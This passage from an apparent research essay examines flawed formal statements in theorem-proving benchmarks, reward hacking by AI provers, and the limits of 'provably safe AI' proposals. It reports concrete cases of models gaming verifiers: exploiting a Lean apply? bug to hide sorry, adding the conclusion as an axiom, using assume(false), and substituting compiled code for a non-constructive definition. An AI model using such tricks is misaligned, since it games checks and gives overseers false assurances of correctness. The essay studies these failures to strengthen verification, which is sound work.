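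AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in DeepMind's collection, and it also runs on new submissions before they are added. A person inspects any result on an open conjecture. Sometimes these checks lead to a correction of the original problem as well as its formalization. Problem 918 asks for an enormous graph (a set of points, some of them joined by edges) that needs very many colours if joined points must have different colours. A draft formalization required every smaller subgraph to need exactly a countable infinity of colours. That is impossible if a subgraph may leave out edges, because a subgraph with no edges needs only one colour. AlphaProof found a trivial solution even for subgraphs that keep every edge between their points. An older paper by Erdős and a coauthor had required "at most" that many colours, and the maintainers corrected the statement to match.

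The collection has also produced many genuine results. Of 100 open statements that its maintainers picked at random, 17 have since moved to the solved list. Thirteen of those have formal proofs, three had already been solved in the literature, and one followed from another new result. Two of h1's eight solutions are proofs of statements that people had already repaired.

The reply is therefore a good one, but it depends on somebody examining each success, which takes longer than it sounds. For Feng and colleagues, the longest and hardest part of the project was finding out whether correct solutions were new and addressed the intended problem. If they had stopped after the first round of grading, they would have published a count of such solutions "substantially higher" than 13. *OEIS Open* had 147 accepted solutions to obscure conjectures, so it's easy to see why nobody did the same work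 there.

The test also depends on knowing how hard the problem should be. It missed the error in Problem 75 because Aletheia's solution was correct and the problem it solved was not trivial. Only outside experts spotted that the problem on the website was not the one Erdős had intended. The website had accurately copied a mistake from one of his papers.

Specifications for programs are worse in this respect. A programmer usually expects the proof to be routine, so an easy proof that a small program is correct doesn't prompt anyone to reread the specification. In the CLEVER tasks, Claude usually managed to verify a program against a specification that was too weak.

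The length of a Lean proof is also a poor guide to difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that AI solved the unit distance problem in an 18-page proof, but formalizing it took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A very short proof is a reason to worry that it exploits a loophole, but a proof that does so could also run to thousands of lines if the library doesn't cover the subject.

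### How FrontierMath Erdős guards its statements

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, built FrontierMath Erdős to test whether models can prove or disprove 68 conjectures in Lean, all of them open in August 2026. Selecting accepted proofs should favour flawed statements most on problems of this kind.

Bloom chose them from the 652 problems then open on his website. He picked the ones he found most interesting and difficult, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most had received much attention in recent decades. This makes loopholes easier to notice, because people have some idea of how hard the problems should be. It also avoids neglected problems, such as 124, where an error can go unnoticed for decades.

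Bloom had already done some of this work for the website. When Erdős had stated a problem ambiguously, Bloom worked out the most sensible version (Quanta Magazine, 2026). For the benchmark, when a problem could still be read in several ways, he chose the reading that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. One problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. An existing Lean version left the number blank for the solver to fill in, so the benchmark instead uses three conjectures, one for each value.

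Fifty of the Lean statements come from DeepMind's collection. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. Epoch AI acknowledged in its announcement that its staff are not Lean experts, that errors may remain, and that it was looking for more expert reviewers. Each model works in a container with no network access, and comparator then checks its proof against a protected copy of the statement. This stops a model from changing the statement but can't detect errors already in it.

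Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other four settled none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra settled three more. The formula predicts that flawed statements make up the largest share of accepted proofs when success rates are this low. If 5% of the 68 statements had loopholes and Astra found 60% of them, about two of its solutions would be worthless. Bloom has studied the ideas in all five solutions and reports no flawed statements among them, but five are too few to show that the benchmark has none.

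The failures of the other four models are more reassuring. None of their 272 attempts produced an accepted proof, and if a statement had an easy loophole, at least one attempt would probably have succeeded. Anyone who publishes a list of hard statements could check for such loopholes by first running provers that need little compute and rereading any statement they settle.

Such a test will raise some false alarms. Problem 74 concerns graphs that are nearly two-colourable, meaning that any finite part can be two-coloured after deleting a few edges. Erdős and two coauthors suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grows with the size of the part. Astra disproved this in all six attempts, once for only $47, by showing that three colours always suffice if the number grows slowly enough. Results that cheap would normally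 suggest a loophole, but Bloom went through the six disproofs and found what looked like three different arguments, all answering the question Erdős had asked.

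## What provers do when acceptance is the reward

An honest prover working through a list of statements will settle the flawed ones because they are easier. A prover can also create a flaw by changing the statement or assuming what it should prove, or it can use a bug to get past the checking software. It may have learned such a trick in training that rewarded accepted proofs, or it may resort to one partway through a task it can't finish.

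### How training spreads a trick

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score is usually a proxy for what the trainer wants, so training also strengthens behaviour that raises the score without achieving the trainer's aim. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

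A formal verifier is a better proxy for correctness than most. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests cover only some inputs and that a reward model (an AI grader) only approximates correctness. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) even calls a formal verifier's signal "entirely non-gameable", provided a formal statement already exists.

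A trick that gets past the checking can spread quickly through training. In an invented example, a prover tries a trick in 1% of its attempts, and 90% of those attempts are accepted, compared with 5% of honest ones. About 15% of the accepted proofs then use the trick. If developers train the prover to imitate its accepted proofs, it will use the trick in about 15% of its attempts after one round of training, 77% after two and 98% after three. Each round multiplies the odds that an attempt uses the trick by 18, the ratio of the two acceptance rates.

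The effect is much weaker on easy problems. If honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, three rounds raise the trick's share only from 1% to about 3%. The trick also cannot spread if the model never tries it.

This suggests that a prover will take the easiest route to acceptance, a trick that it is likely to find and that usually works. If the prover writes its own formal statement, the trick may be to write a weak one. If someone else has locked the statement, the prover has to exploit existing flaws in the statement, the pipeline or the kernel.

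### Fake proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The best-known example of a prover getting an incomplete proof of a locked statement accepted dates from 2025. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a language model trained to write Lean proofs, with Lean's verdict as the reward. Its proofs sometimes used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a lemma that fits the goal. A bug in Lean's front end, fixed in version 4.20.0, let `apply?` leave a hidden `sorry` in a proof without triggering the usual warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three of the prover's claimed proofs relied on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate competition.

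They conclude that provers trained in this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs are not much support for a claim about every loophole. But the case fits well with the argument that provers take the easiest route, because a prover would try `apply?` anyway. It is much less likely to find something like the malformed declaration in the Collatz "disproof" by chance.

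The trick turned out to be more common than three proofs suggest. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the 7-billion-parameter version of the prover on 659 Putnam problems, using an old version of Lean that still had the bug. They compared plain sampling, in which the prover writes many proofs, with a guided search, in which a model proposes intermediate steps in ordinary language and the prover writes several Lean proofs based on each. A step scores well if many of its proofs compile without `sorry` and an AI critic rates it highly. Later attempts go mainly to the high-scoring steps.

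Afterwards Vamshi and Yang ran `#print axioms` on every accepted proof and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems "solved" | Left after the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

The table gives little evidence that the search favours fake proofs, even though a fake raises a step's score as much as a real proof does. The search found more fakes than plain sampling, but also more real proofs, and at 128 attempts the share of fakes was almost the same for both. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the fakes to the search, and each row is a single run. The difference between the two plain sampling rows is more striking, since four times as many attempts added five "solved" problems but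 only one that survived the audit.

The search did not change the model's weights, so the prover must have acquired the trick before the search began. Two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, had access to the same loophole, and the audit found no fake proofs from either. Fake proofs therefore require both an open loophole and a model that tends to use it.

These proofs got past a test program that looked for compiler errors and for the word `sorry` in the source text, but they did not exploit a flaw in the kernel. A one-line check of the axiom list caught all of them. The survey's "non-gameable" may be a fair description of a sound kernel, but developers base the reward on their test program's output.

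### When the model writes its own statement

The other half of the easiest-route argument is that a model will cheat in the statement if it writes both the statement and the proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested this on two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 303 logic puzzles, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each puzzle gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain.

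The model had to translate each premise into a Lean axiom, translate the conclusion into a theorem, and prove either the theorem or its negation. This makes cheating very easy. Custom axioms are a normal part of the task, and there is no library definition to compare them with, so a model can prove anything by adding a convenient premise. Kim and colleagues call it formalization gaming when an unfaithful translation allows a proof that a faithful one would not, whether or not the model intended to cheat.

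In the first design, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in one pass. Kim and colleagues ran it under three conditions:

- The model chose the answer itself.
- The prompt told the model which answer to prove, and each puzzle ran once in each direction. The model could report failure.
- The prompt also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the example of a model reporting failure.

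The Lean code compiled 87% to 99% of the time, but the models didn't use their freedom to force Lean to accept proofs. When they could choose their answer, they said "uncertain" on 27% to 43% of the puzzles, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. When the prompt told them what to prove, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases.

If the premises are consistent, no faithful translation allows proofs of both a conclusion and its negation, so a puzzle with both proofs is suspicious. In FOLIO, 7 to 11 of the 203 puzzles had both, depending on the model and the prompt. Most of those puzzles had contradictory premises, and at most four remained after Kim and colleagues excluded the faulty ones. In Multi-LogiEval, 3 to 11 of the 100 puzzles had both, partly because of unfaithful translations and partly because of flaws in the puzzles.

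An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, also examined 124 wrong answers and attributed 29 of them to unfaithful translations. The share was 35% with the hint and 16% without it. So the hint may have encouraged some gaming, but the numbers are small. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in this design.

That finding depends on a judge that sometimes misses things. One FOLIO conclusion was about a design *by* Max. DeepSeek-R1 translated it as a design that Max *adores* and mentioned the substitution in its written reasoning, but the judge missed it. Gaming that leads to the right answer is even harder to find, because it produces neither a wrong answer nor a pair of contradictory proofs.

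The experiment also measured the models' choices during a task, not the effects of training. Nobody rewarded them for accepted proofs while they worked on the puzzles, and the prompts gave them an honest way to give up. A model trained for many rounds on acceptance alone, with control over its own statements, might behave quite differently.

A few reports describe models weakening statements. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, reports that models sometimes changed a quantifier, strengthened an assumption or proved only a special case while presenting the result as the original theorem. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in a synthetic set of Verus programs had preconditions and postconditions that were always true, which made the programs trivial to verify. It took these as signs of reward hacking and kept only 67 tasks after filtering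 with an AI judge.

But a model can also write trivial specifications because it is following an example in its prompt. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for HumanEval, a set of simple coding tasks, using another team's published method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Of those accepted, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny checked things like termination but not whether the program did its job. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the definitions in the specification. The example in the prompt had no postcondition, and Claude followed it, so these results don't show that Claude was cheating.

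### A lock that was only an instruction

In their second design, Kim and colleagues had the model write the formal statement and the proof in separate steps. It first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. It then received that file and the English text, and had to return the complete file with a proof. The prompt included an instruction not to change the axioms or the theorem, but nothing enforced it.

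GPT-5 added unsupported axioms in 107 of 909 runs, or about 12%. DeepSeek-R1 did so once. Kim and colleagues set aside two of GPT-5's cases because the puzzles themselves were faulty, and the judge sorted the other 105:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| Something that contradicted the premises | 12 |
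| Other | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 often added axioms after an honest attempt had failed. On puzzles where it added them in only some runs, those runs took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without added axioms.

The design was partly to blame. The first step fixed the theorem before anyone had worked out whether it was true. In about a third of the FOLIO puzzles, neither the conclusion nor its negation follows from the premises, so no legitimate proof of either exists. The second prompt still asked for complete code with a valid proof, though the model could give "uncertain" as its final answer. Across three runs, GPT-5 wrongly gave a definite answer to these puzzles 90 times, compared with 13 when it worked in one pass. Added axioms can't explain all 90 errors, because GPT-5 added them in only 73 FOLIO runs.

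In one puzzle, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs an extra rule linking the place to the event. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to prove the conclusion and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", so although it had broken the instruction, it did not pass the result off as a real proof.

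DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the Olympics, which made the premise and conclusion identical. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Its answer, "true", was correct, and the judge did not detect the mistranslation. DeepSeek-R1's errors in the two-stage design were usually in the first step, as in this case. Comparing the two files immediately reveals an added axiom, but not a premise that was wrong from the start.

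Separating the jobs did not prevent unfaithfulness, though it made GPT-5's unfaithfulness easy to find. A tool like comparator would have rejected all 107 files, but it would have passed DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations because it would have used them as the reference.

### Contracts the model could not change

In program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, the single line `assume(false)` can get unproved claims accepted. It makes the verifier treat a falsehood as true from that point on, so every later claim follows. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites one report of a model that learned to use this line, and another of a coding agent that assumed what it had failed to prove and then claimed success.

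Ma and colleagues designed a reward for Dafny and similar languages that makes such tricks unprofitable. An audit compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for assumptions that replace proofs. The score then depends on both the audit and the verifier:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| An honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
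| A complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes something it should prove | −2 or lower |

Partial credit creates its own loophole, because a model could earn points by setting itself trivial goals and meeting them. Ma and colleagues therefore fix the list of things to prove before the attempt begins.

With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out Dafny tasks in which it had to write both code and proof, counting only programs that passed the audit. So a model can learn a great deal when these two ways of cheating are blocked, although we can't tell from these figures how often it would have cheated otherwise.

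Closing these loopholes does not fix flaws already in the specification. A thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), gives an example in which a small Qwen model was trained on 618 Dafny tasks. A program scored 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it changed the preconditions or postconditions or used a known way to switch off checking. The average score on held-out tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58.

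Reading the outputs for five of the held-out tasks cast doubt on this apparently rapid progress. In one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. Dafny correctly accepted the first program, although it is useless. The second program is correct, but the model had little to learn from a task that already included the solution.

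An AI model then rated the tasks in a larger collection, and the filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 as reasonably faithful and not too easy. In a new training run on these tasks, the held-out score peaked at 0.25 and ended at 0.10, compared with 0.54 at the end of the first run. The filtered tasks were harder and required a different output format, so bad specifications don't account for the whole difference. Five tasks are also too few to give a rate. Still, this is the most direct evidence that training on acceptance can push a model towards existing gaps in a specification once the model can no longer edit it.

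### Newer models under a strict grader

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications. The agents had to write the programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. A grader took only the parts an agent was allowed to edit and put them in a fresh copy of the project, so changes to the specifications had no effect. It also rejected unapproved axioms and looked for definitions that made proofs trivial.

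When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 failed to satisfy a specification, they usually hadn't cheated. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, satisfied about 87% of the specifications. The grader rejected 14% of the rest as cheating, or about 2% of the total. "Cheating" is a harsh word for some of these. In a project on Base58, a way of writing data as text, the grader rejected 28 proofs because they depended on a claim that GPT-5.5 had settled with `native_decide`. The claim was true and the tactic is a normal part of Lean, but the grader didn't allow proofs that rely on the compiler. Claude Opus 4.8 left 1,095 specifications unfinished when it had to write both code and proofs. It had not attempted 1,074 of them, and the grader rejected the other 21 for their axioms.

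While developing the benchmark, Ye and colleagues found a much cleverer trick. The task was to write a function that finds the cost of the cheapest path through a network, and to prove that no path costs less. One submission defined the function as, in effect, "the lowest cost, if there is one", which made the proof immediate. Lean's axiom of choice allows this definition without a method for finding the number. The submission also told Lean's compiler to run an ordinary path-finding algorithm instead.

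The compiled program gave the right answer on all 20,440 networks that Ye and colleagues tried, but nobody had proved anything about the code that ran. A stronger specification would not have helped, because the function was correct by definition. The grader now rejects this kind of compiler substitution.

The agents also found gaps in the specifications. One project concerned the assignment problem, for example matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The 409-line reference program uses a fast but complicated method. Three of the four agent configurations instead wrote a 164-line program that tries every possible assignment, which is much easier to prove correct. With 20 workers there are more than two billion billion assignments, so the program would never finish in practice. A customer would surely object, but Ye and colleagues don't count this as cheating, and it isn't, because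 the specifications didn't require speed.

### Who controls the statement

When someone else controls the statement, the evidence supports fairly well the argument that provers take the easiest route to acceptance. Provers in that position used a bug in Lean's front end, weak postconditions, the compiler and the lack of a speed requirement. None of these cases involved a kernel bug. Philipp's tests of a system built by AI agents also fit the argument. Attacks with deliberately planted defects never got past the verified checkers, but in six places they got past the tools that enforce the rules around those checkers. The tests show that this route would have worked, but not that a model would choose it.

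The evidence is much weaker when the model controls the statement. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 could easily have cheated in one pass and mostly didn't. I think training on acceptance would push such a model towards weak statements, because a weak statement would earn the same reward as a good one for less work, but this is an inference from the general theory, not an observed result. None of these experiments tested it directly by training one prover to write its own statements and an identical one on locked statements, then counting the tricks of each kind.

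The argument also leaves out how models differ. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 faced the same unenforced lock, but only GPT-5 regularly added axioms. Of three provers that could have used the `apply?` bug, only one did. To predict what a prover will do, we need to know how it tends to behave as well as which exploits are available.

One way to reduce the pressure is to let the prover report a bad statement instead of exploiting it. In *Vero*, an agent can submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that the reference program violates it. During development, this exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine projects. Two of them, for example, had contradictory requirements for how a program should treat the character "=". But this works only for specifications that require too much. No one can prove that "the result is at least 0" is impossible to satisfy, and a prover whose program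 returns 0 gains nothing by reporting that the requirement is too weak.

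## What this means for claims of provably safe AI

A specification that is too weak spoils a benchmark task. It could do far more damage in some researchers' plans for provably safe AI, because people would rely on the specification to protect them from the same kind of system that writes the proofs.

### Two proposals

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) worry that AI will come to outdo people at everything, including hacking and deception. Even such a system cannot do what is provably impossible, and other machines can check a proof with little computation. They therefore want dangerous equipment to work only after it has checked a proof. A DNA synthesiser would make a sequence only with a proof that the sequence is safe, and the chips that run AI systems would reject any program without a proof that it meets its specification. Their term for software that comes with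 such a proof is proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula proposed in the 1990s.

They expect most deployed programs to be ordinary code, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. AI would discover the algorithms and write the code and the proofs. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches with three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a proof, or at least with an upper limit on the probability of a violation. If W is the world model, A the AI system and S the specification, the verifier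 establishes something like

W, A ⊢ P(violation of S) ≤ p

As with a Lean theorem, the result depends on everything to the left of the ⊢.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier separately. World models range from none, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models formally derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete account of everything people might want. Verifiers have eleven levels, and only the top three give strong guarantees. A single system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

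Both proposals depend on an argument with four premises:

1. People can accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust, because checking a proof is simple.
2. The specification captures the harm that people want to avoid.
3. The world model covers every relevant thing that can happen.
4. The system that people deploy is the one in the proof.

If all four are true, the deployed system will not cause the harm, or will cause it no more often than the proved limit allows.

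### Accepting a proof from an untrusted AI

According to Tegmark and Omohundro, even the most powerful AI "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem". This is true of mathematics, but in the summer of 2026 Lean's official kernel could accept a proof of a false theorem. Checking each proof with several up-to-date checkers, one of them verified, makes the claim reasonable again. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code.

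A harder problem is producing a proof in the first place, because nobody knows how to prove much about a large neural network. In *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk, Tegmark described a way round this. An automated tool extracted the algorithm, as Python code, from a network that had learned to add numbers, and people then used Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark called it a toy example. Critics doubt that such methods will keep up. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk, is broadly in favour of verified software but argues that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

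Another approach is to keep the neural network and prove something about its behaviour. Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, proposes using certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that imply a safety property and are much easier to check than to find.

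For an invented example, take a controller that regulates the water level in a tank. Let x be the distance in centimetres between the level and its target, positive if the level is too high. Each minute the controller halves this distance, and changes in the inflow then move the level by some amount d, which is at most 1 cm in either direction:

new x = x/2 + d, with |d| ≤ 1

The certificate is the range from −2 to 2. If x is in that range, then x/2 is between −1 and 1, so the new x is again between −2 and 2. A level that starts within 2 cm of the target therefore stays within 2 cm of it forever. The checker has to verify only this one step, regardless of who found the range or why. If a neural controller replaced the halving rule, the checker would have to verify the step for every output the network can produce within the range. That is harder, but still easier than searching for the certificate.

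The first premise is fairly well supported where a proof or certificate exists. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who founded the programme, said that feedback from a trusted kernel is much harder for an AI system to "reward hack" than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. The evidence from provers that could not change the statement they had to prove fits this, since they mostly exploited gaps outside the kernel.

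Among the programme's open questions, Ammann notes that the approach assumes people can use AI agents without blindly trusting them, but that how much they gain still depends on how aligned and reliable those agents are. One reason is probably that AI will also help write the specifications and world models, which no kernel can check.

### Writing down what counts as harm

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that many valuable requirements are much simpler than "don't drive humanity extinct". They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. One version would be that for every session the computer opens, someone presented a valid credential for that session.

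A requirement that nobody can log in without valid credentials is easy to write, but a computer that never lets anyone in satisfies it. This is easily fixed by also requiring that valid credentials work. The specification also permits a thief to log in with a stolen password, which is harder to fix because the computer receives the same characters from the thief as from the owner. A proof of the requirement would still be valuable because it would rule out a large class of attacks, but it would not establish that only the right people can get in.

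Harm is much harder to define than access. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it *believes* is harmful avoids that problem, but requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases. A measurable proxy for harm may also fail once an AI system optimises for it (Goodhart's law).

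Proponents of provably safe AI suggest several ways to deal with the difficulty of specifying safety. Designers can use a conservative specification, which rules out some safe behaviour to rule out all dangerous behaviour, although this makes the system less useful. They can also specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can write down what it means for a car's camera software to recognise pedestrians correctly, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalize. AI systems could also propose specifications, criticise them and generate cases where two candidates disagree. Like comparing two formalizations of a theorem, looking for disagreements misses anything that both candidates omit.

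Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the difficulty is not special to their approach, because most approaches to AI safety need a formal account of what the AI should aim for. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers another method, but it doesn't help justify the word "guaranteed", which proponents of the other methods mostly don't use.

### Objections to the world model

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* is the most detailed attack on both proposals. Dickson mainly objects that proofs are about symbols, and that engineers have nothing like a complete symbolic description of the physical world.

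The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, is one example. Engineers used a formal tool to show that certain internal flaws would not cause the lander's software to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If verification had removed every software failure and changed nothing else, the failure rate would have fallen from about 50% to about 40%. That would be an improvement, but it would not make the landing provably safe.

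DNA synthesis is Dickson's other main example. Proving that an arbitrary sequence cannot harm people would require predicting what it does in a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, which was near the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a disease may take years to develop. *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes the task as "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

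A commenter on Dickson's essay called this a straw man, because the proposals concern narrower questions. Dalrymple and colleagues do mention synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A machine can enforce that by comparing each order with a list, without simulating anyone's body. But the proposals also make the broader claim. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", and Dickson quotes Dalrymple and colleagues proposing a limit on the risk of harmful applications in general. The narrow version is feasible, but it offers no protection against unlisted pathogens, and new pathogens are what people have most reason to fear from an AI system that can design them.

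*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on physics might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. This seems the least serious of the problems. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. More importantly, they concede in a footnote that even perfect physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn from observation.

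Dickson's complaint that they propose no solution to this is a little harsh, because they suggest inferring the facts from data and making conservative allowances for uncertainty. But they don't explain how to get enough data. Dickson mentions a Google project that mapped one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three general replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model:

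- A world model can include uncertainty, so a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee instead of a false one.
- If an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.
- Every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The second reply is the weakest. An AI system may have an accurate model that people cannot read or audit. Also, an attacker needs to understand only one way of causing harm, while a proof of safety has to cover all of them. The third reply is right, and it is a good reason to write world models, but an assumption can be explicit and still be false.

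When people are part of the model, one form of the first reply is to have the model allow a whole set of behaviours rather than predict what a person will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. This avoids the need for a theory of human psychology, but it can make useful systems impossible to verify. Suppose the model lets any pedestrian step off the kerb at any moment, which takes about half a second. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in that time. If the car must never hit anyone, it can only pass pedestrians very slowly. To prove that a car is safe at normal speeds, the designers have to leave out of the model some things that pedestrians occasionally do.

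Defenders of provable safety also answer that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design a system so that its safety is easy to prove. Engineers already design bridges this way, using simplified models and generous margins. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade. A proof could show that a design follows all the relevant rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the engineer. Simplified models and margins work well for bridges because engineers have learned from many failures which effects matter, but they have no such record for a new kind of AI system.

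### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

In the tank example, the proof assumes that the inflow moves the level by at most 1 cm. If a storm raises that to 1.5 cm, a level of 2 cm can rise to 2.5 cm, then 2.75 cm, and eventually almost 3 cm. The certificate is still a valid proof about the model, but the model no longer describes the tank.

Bad luck exposed the mistake here, but an AI system that searches for the best plan can expose such mistakes far more often than luck would. Suppose, in another invented example, that a chemical plant has 100 possible settings, and someone has proved within a world model that all of them keep the pressure below its limit. The model omits corrosion, which causes leaks at the five hottest settings. An operator choosing a setting at random would have a 5% chance of causing a leak. Hotter settings also produce more, so an AI system that maximises output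 will always choose one of those five.

The AI system can choose a hot setting without knowing about the corrosion or intending harm. The model omits the corrosion caused by running the plant hot, so the hottest settings look better than they are, and a search for the best setting leads to them. The proof remains valid because the pressure never exceeds the limit in the model. A hostile system that knew about the corrosion could choose a hot setting deliberately and submit the same proof.

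Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the danger of strong optimisation, and partly for this reason they require a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that optimising further gains nothing. In the plant, though, the optimisation comes from the separate goal of maximising output. The designers would have to limit that goal as well, for example by accepting any setting that meets a production target. If 40 settings meet the target, including the five dangerous ones, a random choice among them causes a leak one time in eight, compared with every time under maximisation and one time in 20 for a random choice from all 100.

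The same effect undermines a simple formula that Dalrymple and colleagues use to show how model error can enter a guarantee. Suppose a policy provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy should then satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, this gives about 90% after 100 steps but about 37% after 1,000. Keeping the figure at 99% for 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000. ε must also be the error rate in the situations this policy brings about. Engineers who measured how often the plant's model was wrong at typical settings would get a reassuring figure that didn't apply to the setting the AI chose.

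### What a proof of 0.01% is worth

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of serious harm is at most 0.01% within the model, and experts think there is a 2% chance that the model omits a relevant process. These figures are invented. If the model omits something, the proof gives no protection, so in the worst case harm is certain:

P(harm) ≤ 2% × 1 + 98% × 0.01% ≈ 2.01%

The proof therefore supports a claim of about 2%, 200 times the proved figure. Even a proof of zero harm inside the model would leave about 2%, so perfecting the strongest part would hardly help, as in the earlier sum for checkers and statements.

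The real risk may be lower, because many omissions are harmless. If an omission led to harm only one time in ten, the total risk would be about 0.2%. But designers can't assume such a low rate for a system that optimises hard, because optimisation may lead it into the situations where the omission matters.

People have to estimate the 2% from tests, past experience with similar models, and expert judgement, because no verifier can supply it. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise safety testing for relying on strong assumptions, such as that a system will meet the same kinds of situation in use as in the tests. An estimate of how often a world model is wrong needs the same kind of assumption. Designers can use several world models to account for disagreements between them, but this doesn't help with a process that all of them leave out.

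Runtime monitoring probably helps more. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car includes software that checks during driving whether the model's assumptions still hold, and switches to a simpler backup system if they don't. A monitor on the tank could raise an alarm as soon as the inflow moved the level by more than 1 cm. But it can only detect violations that its designers know how to measure, and the plant had no corrosion sensor.

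### Whether the proof is about the deployed system

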